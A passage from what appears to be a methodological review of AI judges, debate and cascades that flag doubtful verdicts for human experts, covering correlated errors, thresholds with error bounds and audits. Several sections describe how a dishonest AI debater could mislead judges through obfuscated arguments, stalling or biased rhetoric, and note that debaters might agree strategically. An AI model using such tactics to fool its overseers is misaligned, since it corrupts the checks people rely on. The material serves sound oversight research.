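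Qian also found that how often models say they agree depends heavily on their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to look for common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when told to stress-test the other's position. Their choices barely changed in either case. A flag built from phrases such as "I disagree" would mostly measure the effect of the prompt, so the flag should compare the systems' verdicts instead.

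Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that a majority vote among AI judges can fail even when individual judges have the right answer, and they offer a proof that debate among the judges improves on a fixed vote. Even if that holds for a given set of judges, the 80 disputed items show that debate can improve verdicts while making the flag for expert review less reliable, so evaluators would still want to keep the votes from before the debate.

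### A vote before calling a human

In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full procedure, with what they call multi-agent deliberation before any question goes to a human. A small model answers first. If its confidence is too low, four copies of it answer separately, each with a different role such as "Misconception Detector", and the majority answer stands if enough copies agree. If not, a larger model goes through the same two steps, and questions still in doubt go to a human expert. A question can use ten model calls before it reaches the expert. The copies never read each other's answers, so the system tests voting without discussion, despite its name.

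The design extends a simpler one by Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which a small model, a large model and a human take their turns without any votes. Chang and colleagues compared the two on five sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using two families of models. The version with votes was more accurate in eight of the ten comparisons. With the Llama models, the largest gain was on the medical exam questions of MedQA:

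| System | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 60.89% |
| Vote of four copies of the larger model | 64.00% |
| Small model, large model, human | 68.20% |
| The same with votes added | 86.44% |

These figures can't show how well the machines did, because the study assumes the human expert is always right and counts every question that reached the expert as correct. Chang and colleagues show the share of questions that reached the expert in a bar chart without numbers. They do report that 44.40% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, stopped at the first stage, so at most 55.6% can have reached the expert.

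For MedQA, the accuracy figure allows a rough calculation. If the answers that the machines kept were right with probability p, the human must have answered a share (0.8644 − p) ÷ (1 − p) of the questions:

| Accuracy of the answers the machines kept | Share answered by the human |
|---|---|
| 64% | 62% |
| 75% | 46% |
| 85% | 10% |

The published accuracy is compatible with both the first row, where the flag is assumed to have picked out errors no better than chance, and the last, where it is assumed to have worked very well. Chang and colleagues also do not compare the two systems at an equal number of human answers, so the 18-point gain could come from better machine answers or from more human ones.

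The settings make it plausible that the system relies heavily on the human expert. An optimiser sets the confidence thresholds by minimising the error rate plus 10⁻⁷ times the cost, with an expert's answer assigned a cost of 10. Taken as written, one human answer counts a millionth as much as one wrong answer. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, a review counted a fifth as much as a wrong verdict. With thresholds fixed at 0.6, the system reached 59.7% on MedQA, less than the larger model's vote achieved alone. The optimiser raised this to 86.4%, presumably by sending more questions to later stages, including the last.

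Cheap signals can also decide which items get a debate. In *SELENE*, Verma, Gupta and colleagues start a debate only when a model's stated confidence doesn't match the probabilities behind its answer, or when answers differ in meaning. Lee and Kim's labelling procedure followed a similar order. Verma, Gupta and colleagues also warn that long debates become redundant and lose quality. Screening items before debate would save at most a few hundred dollars on the science answers, but it could make debate worthwhile for items that a reviewer can check in two minutes.

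### Two signals without any argument

The flag that takes the least extra computation in these studies is the length of a model's own reasoning. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more on questions they get wrong. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) gave three such models 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and sent the questions with the longest reasoning to a human. They also assumed the human was perfect. For Qwen3 235B, sending 7.5% of the questions to the human cut the error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%.

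This implies a flag recall of roughly 67% and a lift of about 9. But Qwen3 made only about 14 errors on the 500 questions, of which the flag caught 9 or 10, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 85%. The result may also carry over poorly to other models. For DeepSeek R1, passing on 7.5% of questions removed about two points of its 5.8% error rate, a lift of about 5. For OpenAI's o3, the signal gave no improvement, which Zellinger and Thomson suspect is due to OpenAI's own optimisation of the reasoning process.

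The other cheap signal is how surprising a second model finds the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model read the question and the answer, and take the probability that it gives to each token of the answer as it goes along. The *cross-model perplexity* is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability of token t. If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10. An answer that the second model fully expected would score 1. The second model doesn't write anything, so the check costs much less than a critique.

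On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, a second model's surprise at the first model's answer had an average AUROC of 0.73 for spotting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty about its own answer. The advantage was greatest when the first model made confident mistakes. OLMo 7B's own uncertainty was no better than chance (0.50), while the surprise of a similar-sized model from another family had an AUROC of 0.90. The second model did not need to be stronger than the first, at least on MMLU.

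The results were weaker elsewhere. On GSM8K, where the answers contain worked reasoning, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.70 for the four pairs that Gorbett and Jana list. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the first model's own uncertainty was often as good a signal as the second model's perplexity. A page of science reasoning is closer to GSM8K, and the second model's perplexity may reflect the page's wording as much as its errors. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the answers worked better than perplexity but took ten to a hundred times as much computing. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that evaluators would use.

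Both signals also predict whether an *answer* is wrong, but an evaluator needs to know whether the *verdict* on it is wrong. If the judge has already marked a bad answer incorrect, an expert who reviews it only confirms the verdict. For the science answers, the evaluators should therefore look at the length of the judge's reasoning rather than the evaluated model's. They could send experts the answers that the judge passed but that had high surprise under a second model. Neither Zellinger and Thomson nor Gorbett and Jana tested either use.

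### Why these lifts can't be ranked

The flag with the highest lift isn't necessarily the best, because the highest lift a flag can reach depends on the error rate and the flag rate. The table gives the lift of four flags and the highest lift each could have reached, which is 1 divided by the larger of those two rates.

| Flag | Items | Wrong before review | Flag rate | Lift | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
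| Long reasoning, Qwen3 (Zellinger and Thomson) | Hard maths questions | 2.8% | 7.5% | about 9 | 13.3 |
| Long reasoning, DeepSeek R1 (Zellinger and Thomson) | Hard maths questions | 5.8% | 7.5% | about 5 | 13.3 |
| Split vote of three models (Kota) | News events | 17.1% | 17.7% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Judge's confidence after a debate (Carro and colleagues) | Science and technology statements | 38.7% | 72.4% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

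Reasoning length has by far the highest lift, and debate has the lowest. But the human judges in the last row were wrong on 39% of the statements, so no flag could have a lift above 2.6 on them. Dividing each lift by its highest possible value doesn't make the comparison fair either. The confidence flag would then rank first, at about 80% of its maximum, but it selects 72.4% of the items, and selecting that many at random would score 72%.

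Evaluators could compare the signals fairly in a single run, because the steps leading up to a full debate produce all the other signals. The judge first marks the answer without help and gives its confidence. The critic then takes a position, the judge marks again after reading the critique, and the debaters finish the debate before the judge gives a last verdict. Experts mark every item, and the evaluators compare how many wrong verdicts each signal would have caught if each had flagged the same share of items, say 20%.

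No published study appears to have made this comparison, but some of the data needed for it is available. Elasky and colleagues have released the stored outputs of their experiments, which include the critic's position and the judge's verdicts with and without a critique on the same problems. Anyone could use these to count how many of the errors the judge made without a critique would have been flagged by the critic's disagreement, at least for code and logic puzzles, without running new debates.

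## Wrong verdicts that raise no flag

Whichever signal the evaluators choose, it will miss some wrong verdicts, and those verdicts will stand. In the running example, this happens with 30 of the 800 answers that no scientist reads. The table sorts such errors by cause, for debates in which the debaters choose their own positions and the evaluators record those positions beforehand.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Disagreement flag | Uncertainty flag |
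|---|---|---|
| Both debaters make the same mistake | Blind | Blind, unless the judge knows better than both |
| A persuasive false argument wins over the judge | Works if one debater held the right view | Blind |
| The argument has a flaw that nobody can locate | Works if one debater objects anyway | Blind if the judge trusts the argument |
| The evidence points both ways, but the judge gives a firm verdict | Catches some | Mostly blind |
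| The question or its reference answer is faulty | Blind if the debaters share a reading or defer to the reference | Blind if the judge does the same |

### Errors that the debaters share

Agreement between two systems is reassuring only if they tend to err on different items. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures this. Write 1 for each item a system gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right, and do the same for the other system. Then ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two columns, which statisticians call the phi coefficient. If each system is wrong on a share e of yes-or-no items, each column has variance e(1 − e), and

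share of items that both get wrong = e² + ρe(1 − e).

When both systems answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they give the same answer, so disagreement cannot flag the item. If each system has error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the flag misses a share e + ρ(1 − e) of either system's errors. Suppose each system is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items, so the flag misses 10% of either system's errors. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 1% + 0.6 × 9% = 6.4% of items, and the flag misses 64%.

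| Error correlation | Both wrong, per 1,000 items | Flagged | Flag recall | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 126 | 63% | 4.2% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 72 | 36% | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 91 | 18 | 9% | 9.3% |

The number of flags falls as the correlation rises. Two less similar systems with the same accuracy would have produced more than 72 disputes in 1,000 items, so an evaluator might mistake the low count for a sign of accuracy.

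Two systems that write their own answers, instead of marking someone else's, can both be wrong and still disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often wrong models agree, using the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

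If the HELM figure applied to the row with a correlation of 0.6, the two systems would give the same wrong answer on about 38 of the 64 items that both get wrong. The flag would then miss 38% of the errors instead of 64%. The gain could be much smaller, because *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. That rate would leave 56 of the 64 items unflagged. Free-form science answers can be wrong in more ways than multiple-choice answers, so the two systems may disagree more often when both are wrong.

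Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two responses on RewardBench, a set of pairs whose better response is already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, flagging only the items where two such judges disagree would miss about 60% of either judge's errors. On a set of safety comparisons, the three were right only 71% of the time and their error correlation was 0.60, so flagging disagreements would miss about 72% of either judge's errors. Kota's older models had similar error correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69.

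More judges help less than their number suggests. With k judges and an average correlation ρ, the votes carry about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

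In Kohli's data, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them. Flagging any dissent would send the other 681 to an expert and catch 251 of the 280 errors in the judges' majority verdicts, a recall of 90% but a lift of only 1.3. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed, so ordinary items should produce fewer errors.

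*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found a lower correlation, 0.285, among seven older models on 555 multiple-choice questions. On 99.8% of the questions, at least one model was right, so flagging any disagreement would have missed almost no wrong verdicts. But the weakest model was right on only about 63%, so flagging any disagreement would also have sent more than a third of the questions to experts.

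Two debaters presumably share the most mistakes when they are copies of one model, as in many debate experiments. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that, on competition mathematics, a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. Assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt did not fix this.

When the debaters agree on a wrong verdict, neither argues against it, so the item is flagged only if the judge is uncertain on its own. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two vendors' decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two types made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high effort setting.

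Debaters might also agree for strategic reasons, and a flag that relies on their disagreement would not reveal it.

### Arguments that make the judge confidently wrong

If the critic correctly disputes an answer but the proposer persuades the judge, as could have happened on question 17 in the earlier example, only the disagreement flag can catch the error.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports that rhetoric alone could move the verdict in debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, using jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim that anchors the reader. The rewritten side still had to argue from the facts of the story. Across 369 judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it accused the culprit or an innocent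 suspect. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore reflect arguments selected for their power to mislead, and ordinary arguments probably mislead less. But training that rewards a model for whatever persuades judges also selects for misleading arguments.

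Judges also can't assume the false side will argue badly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own views, but also that defending the opposite view can lead models to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments.

Some false claims take much longer to refute than to make. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, describes a dishonest debater who uses such claims to stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. It also considers a statement that is true only if many separate facts all hold. The honest debater has to establish every fact, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. If the debate is too short for one debater to establish them all alone, then in the paper's model the best answer to give is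 one half. That answer is wrong, but a judge who accepted it would raise an uncertainty flag.

*Obfuscated arguments* are harder to deal with. Buhl and colleagues define one as an argument that both debaters know is flawed, but neither can find the flaw without an impractical amount of computation. They call this the primary failure mode for their plan to train AI systems by debate.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no factors below X and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of these claims is false. But an opponent who could tell which for any X could use that ability to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor well-chosen numbers of this size. The opponent can therefore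 only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

In that example the honest side has a short proof, so a judge might still spot the trick. With a long scientific argument the judge may have no such help, because a critic can also claim that a sound argument contains a mistake somewhere. Suppose an answer has 100 steps and the judge has time to check ten of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the judge has a 90% chance of missing it. If the judge initially thought the answer was equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step, ten clean checks should raise their confidence that it is sound only from 50% to about 53%.

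A judge who reasoned this way would remain uncertain, so the item would go to an expert. Obfuscation therefore harms flagging less than it harms a training method that needs correct verdicts. But the judge would also end near 53% on every sound answer of that length, and the uncertainty flag would send all of those to experts too. A less careful judge would take ten clean checks as strong evidence and pass the wrong answer without a flag. The disagreement flag still works in that case if the critic has solved the problem independently and knows that the answer is wrong. Evaluators should therefore let the critic object even when it can't point to a faulty step.

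*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes new rules for debates that break a problem into smaller ones. Under earlier rules, a dishonest debater could, with little computation, force an honest one to solve an intractable problem in order to win. Under the new rules, the honest debater can provably win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, given certain stability assumptions. Evaluators would have to judge whether a page of science reasoning meets those assumptions.

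### Firm verdicts on mixed evidence

A judge can also be sure of a verdict when the evidence does not support any firm verdict. In one version of this, which Xu calls Cherry-pick Override, a judge has evidence for and against a claim but gives a verdict that reflects only one side. The test used 150 claims from the fact-checking data set AVeriTeC, all of which its annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. Their instructions included a rule against reducing a conflict to one side and three worked examples of the "conflicting" label.

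A panel of three models still gave a firm verdict on 28 of the 150 claims (18.7%). Four newer judges, tested one at a time, did so on between 21.3% and 48.0% of them. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96.

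Confidence did not reliably identify these errors. The panel's average confidence was above 0.85 on 24 of the 28 claims. Sending every firm verdict with confidence below 0.90 to an expert would have caught 12 of the 28 errors, but also sent 13 of the panel's 78 correct firm verdicts for review. The probabilities of the verdict tokens did not help either. In a separate run where one model wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.9999.

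Flagging split votes would have caught about half of the wrong verdicts. Of the 27 claims where all three votes were readable, the panel was unanimous on 14. On the other 13, two judges agreed and the third declined to take a side.

Xu's follow-up experiment suggests a better signal. Each judge saw the same evidence again in a new conversation and was asked whether it contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict on 29 of the 44 claims where it had wrongly given a firm verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. Where their firm verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict on only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively. One extra question could catch roughly two-thirds of these errors with few false alarms. However, two other judges failed Xu's check on whether they could answer the question reliably, and Xu did not complete a planned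 human review of the conflict labels.

The running example allows only two verdicts on each science answer, so an answer that is right under one common definition and wrong under another still gets a firm verdict. When Xu's panel had no label for conflict, it gave a firm verdict on 88.7% of the conflicting claims. Evaluators could add a third label, such as "depends", and send every item given that label to an expert.

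### Faulty questions and reference answers

Sometimes the item is flawed. Of the 600 questions in the benchmark that Nee and colleagues used, 45 (7.5%) had ambiguous or duplicate answer options. If both debaters read an ambiguous question the same way, they agree, the judge is confident, and the question never reaches an expert who might notice the other reading.

A wrong reference answer can also lead the debaters and the judge to mark a correct answer wrong, because they may all defer to it if they can see it. If it is hidden from them, they may all reject it, and evaluators can flag the item when that happens, as in the audit of benchmark answer keys described earlier.

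Faulty references also distort the measured correlation between systems' errors. Suppose the reference is wrong on 30 of 1,000 items, and two systems answer all 30 correctly, so both are marked wrong on them. If each system also makes 70 real errors, independently of the other, about five of those will fall on the same items. Both systems would then be marked wrong on 35 items, giving a measured correlation of 0.28, although the real errors are unrelated.

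To test the effect of wrong labels, Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed 1% to 10% of them, which only moved the average correlation among ten judges from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. Frontier judges are wrong on about 8%, so faulty labels could account for a much larger part of their apparent overlap.

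### Why missed errors matter more than their number suggests

Random marking errors tend to even out when evaluators compare two models, but errors that all the debaters share are biased in one direction. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Wrong reports of a contradiction made up 51% of the mistakes on those items, although contradiction was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

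Suppose the evaluators test two models that each get 800 of the 1,000 science questions right, and the scientists correct every flagged verdict. Model A makes the same kinds of mistakes as the debaters, so 60 of its 200 wrong answers are marked correct without a flag, compared with 20 of Model B's. Model A therefore scores 86% and Model B 82%. The usual standard error for the difference is about 1.6 points, so the gap would look statistically significant, and adding questions would make it look more so.

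There is evidence that AI judges do favour models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine AI judges mark free-form answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured the similarity of two models by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong, adjusted for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

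The expected agreement takes both models' accuracy into account, so two good models do not count as similar merely because both are usually right.

After controlling for the accuracy of the model being marked, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

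These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Across 130 models, they also found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

Kim and colleagues show that a judge can also underrate the best models. They used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because it counted the mistakes they shared with the judge as correct. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions the judge had got wrong. A debate procedure built from last year's models could likewise underrate this year's, particularly on the hardest questions, where the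 new models' advantage should show.

Shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two ways of testing whether one system was better than another. One treated each judge's vote as separate evidence, and the other counted each item once. On some sets of questions, 28% of the comparisons were significant only when each vote counted separately.

### Debaters from different developers

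Choosing debaters from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM, with other factors held constant. Among the frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the result on RewardBench, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

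They found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between frontier models and small open models. That sounds like a reason to pair a strong debater with a weak one, but a low correlation does not guarantee a good flag. For two systems with error rates e₁ and e₂,

share of items that both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The table applies this to their RewardBench figures, where frontier models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and small open models on 34%. A frontier model gives the automated verdict in every row.

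| Second system | Error correlation | Flag recall | Flag rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, same developer | 0.40 | 53% | 12% | 4.5 |
| Frontier model, different developer | 0.42 | 52% | 11% | 4.5 |
| Small open model | 0.07 | 57% | 35% | 1.6 |

Replacing the second frontier model with a small open one raises recall by about five points but triples the number of reviews, and most of the extra flags come from the small model's mistakes. If the evaluators can review 35% of the items, they would do better to keep two frontier models from different developers and use the remaining reviews on randomly chosen unflagged items. Together, the flagged and random reviews would catch about 65% of the errors.

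Choosing debaters from a company other than the one whose model is being evaluated should reduce favouritism towards closely related models. But if a leaderboard covers every major developer, none is left to supply outside debaters. Models from different companies also share many errors, so evaluators need experts to check some of the unflagged items too. This is the only way to find out how many errors the debaters share on that evaluation's items.

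## Setting the threshold and auditing the unflagged items

Time that experts spend on unflagged items is time they can't spend on flagged ones, so evaluators have to decide how to divide it. Franc and colleagues described two rules they can follow. The first, in effect a budget rule, fixes coverage, the share of verdicts that stand without expert review. This determines how much expert time is needed but leaves the error rate unknown. The second is in effect a risk rule, which sets the largest acceptable selective risk, the error rate among the verdicts that stand, and lets the amount of expert time vary. Evaluators can't follow the risk rule until experts have checked some of the verdicts that would otherwise stand.

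The budget rule needs only a good ranking, but ranking items by doubt can waste reviews on those that experts themselves would dispute. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty caused by such disagreement, which more reviews can't remove, from uncertainty caused by the judge's lack of knowledge, which they can reduce. Lail had a judge model predict how 100 people's labels would divide on each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Getting more labels for the tenth of the items where the judge seemed to lack the most knowledge removed 83% more prediction error than choosing items by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did about as well as choosing by lack of knowledge. Most science answers have one right verdict, so the distinction matters less for them, but a second or third expert adds little on a question that divides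 the field.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled items

To follow the risk rule, evaluators draw a random sample of *calibration items*, run the debate on them, and have experts mark every one. They then try thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. At each threshold, they count the verdicts confident enough to stand (n) and how many of those are wrong (k).

The observed error rate, k ÷ n, isn't a safe guide, because a lucky sample can make a bad threshold look good. Evaluators instead calculate an upper bound, which is the largest error rate r that satisfies

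P(k or fewer errors in n verdicts, if the true error rate is r) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the risk they accept of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit. They lower the threshold step by step until the bound first exceeds the limit.

Suppose the evaluators want a selective risk of at most 5% with 90% confidence (δ = 0.1). They label 300 calibration items, and the judge's confidence scores are distributed roughly as in the earlier calibration table.

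| Lowest confidence that stands | Verdicts that stand | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 4 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 240 | 9 | 3.75% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 270 | 17 | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 60% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 12.6% |

Only the first row passes, so every verdict below 90% confidence goes to an expert. That is 40% of the items, twice the flag rate of the running example. The 80% threshold would also have met the limit, since its true selective risk in the earlier table was 3.75%, but 300 items are too few to show this, and about 700 would be needed.

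Labeling the calibration items also takes a lot of expert time. If the 300 calibration items come from the set of 1,000, the experts still have to review 40% of the other 700. That makes 580 reviews, which would take 435 hours, and the evaluators have 150. A guaranteed threshold therefore suits much larger sets, or a procedure that evaluators will use many times without changing it.

The fixed order matters because evaluators who try many thresholds and keep the best one get many chances to pass by luck. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried. With a single threshold, 45 verdicts without an error are enough to meet the 5% limit at 90% confidence. With 1,000 thresholds and the correction, meeting the same limit takes 180 verdicts without an error.

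### Trust or Escalate and its successors

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this method to AI judges that pick the better of two responses. The method guarantees that, on the items a judge chooses to decide, it agrees with the majority of human annotators at least as often as the user specifies. The study did not use debate, and nobody reviewed the items the judges declined to decide.

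The confidence measure, Simulated Annotators, prompts the judge up to five times. In each prompt, the judge sees a few examples of one human annotator's preferences and predicts that annotator's choice. The confidence is the average probability the judge gives the winning response, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. Examples with randomly assigned preferences achieved 0.113 and 0.71, so most of the gain came from varying the prompt.

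Three judges ran in sequence, first the small Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and each passed along the items where its confidence was low. The table gives averages over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 calibration items. The target was 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chat responses.

| Method | Coverage, summaries | Runs that met the target | Coverage, chat | Runs that met the target |
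|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold based on the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, with thresholds based on the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Evaluators who relied on the observed error rate would have missed their target about half the time. Using the upper bound on the error rate instead fixed this with almost no loss of coverage.

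On the chat data, GPT-4 alone disagreed with the human label on about 215 items in 1,000. The three judges decided 632 of the 1,000 and disagreed with the human label on about 90 of them. Having people settle the other 368 would have removed roughly 58% of GPT-4's disagreements by reviewing 37% of the items, a modest lift of about 1.6. People also agreed with each other less on the undecided items (82%, compared with 90% on the rest), so some of those reviews would have gone to matters of taste.

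Later papers keep the method but change other steps. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces Simulated Annotators with a learned confidence measure and reports that it met the target more reliably on four data sets. Setting the threshold equal to the target never met the target on two of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidate responses by first making a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer.

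*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is the version closest to marking science answers. Its judge marks factual answers correct or incorrect without seeing a reference. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and tries again under a second threshold. Items that are still doubtful count as cases for human review, though no human reviewed them. Badshah and colleagues search over many pairs of thresholds, but their proof covers only a pair fixed in advance, so they also report a stricter version with the correction for multiple tries. Evaluators who want the guarantee need the stricter version.

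The thresholds in CascadeDebate and in Lee and Kim's labelling procedure, described earlier, came with no such guarantee.

### When new items differ from the calibration items

The guarantee holds only if the calibration items and the new items are random draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a change in the models under evaluation by calibrating on responses from one group of chat models and testing on responses from another. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs, and coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the judges stayed the same and both groups of models answered the same kind of chat request.

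A new model under test would raise the error rate among confident verdicts if its wrong answers were more convincing or if it shared more mistakes with the debaters. The increase would not show in the judge's confidence.

Changing the debaters or the judge invalidates the old threshold, since 90% on one judge's scale may correspond to 60% on another's. Evaluators have to recalibrate whenever they upgrade any of the models.

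A change in the mix of subjects can push the selective risk above the limit. Suppose the risk is 1% on chemistry questions and 7% on physics questions. A calibration set with equal numbers of each (and equal coverage) gives 4%, below a limit of 5%. If the next evaluation is nine-tenths physics, the risk is 6.4%, even though the judge has not changed.

### Grading the graders without an answer key

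Without an expert, evaluators can learn only a limited amount about such a change from the machines' verdicts. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what agreement and disagreement between graders can establish. If two graders disagree, they can't both be completely right. If they agree on everything, they could both be right every time or wrong every time, so logic alone can't rule out any level of accuracy.

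When two systems give correct-or-incorrect verdicts and disagree on 80 of 1,000 items, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 80, so at least one system made 40 or more errors. In the earlier example with those numbers, each system had made 100 errors, including 60 shared errors that no comparison between them could detect.

Corrada-Emmanuel builds an alarm on the same principle, using only how often each grader gives each label. On 25 comparisons of chat responses, one grader called 10 of them ties and GPT-4 called 3. No answer key would let both graders be right more than about 46% of the time on every label. If the evaluators had required 50% accuracy on every label, the alarm would have gone off without any human marking, though it couldn't have shown which grader was at fault. GPT-4's accuracy on ties was about 14%, so the 46% limit greatly understated the problem. Evaluators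 can use such a test as a warning, but the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the verdicts are right.

### Auditing the unflagged items

An *audit sample* avoids the problem of changed conditions because it comes from the evaluation itself. The evaluators draw unflagged items at random, and an expert marks them without seeing the automated verdicts. The same upper bound as before then applies to the error rate among all unflagged items. With 95% confidence, it is at most:

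| Errors found | 100 items audited | 300 items audited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 8.9% | 3.0% |

If the audit finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. An audit of 300 items that finds no errors is therefore compatible with a true error rate of 1%, or eight wrong verdicts among the 800.

In the running example, an audit of 100 of the 800 unflagged items finds 4 errors. The evaluators multiply by eight to estimate 32 errors among all 800, close to the true 30. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 800 × √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 100), or about 31 either way. That puts the low end of the range at 1 error, which is impossible because the audit found 4. An exact interval, which suits small counts better, runs from about 9 to 79 errors.

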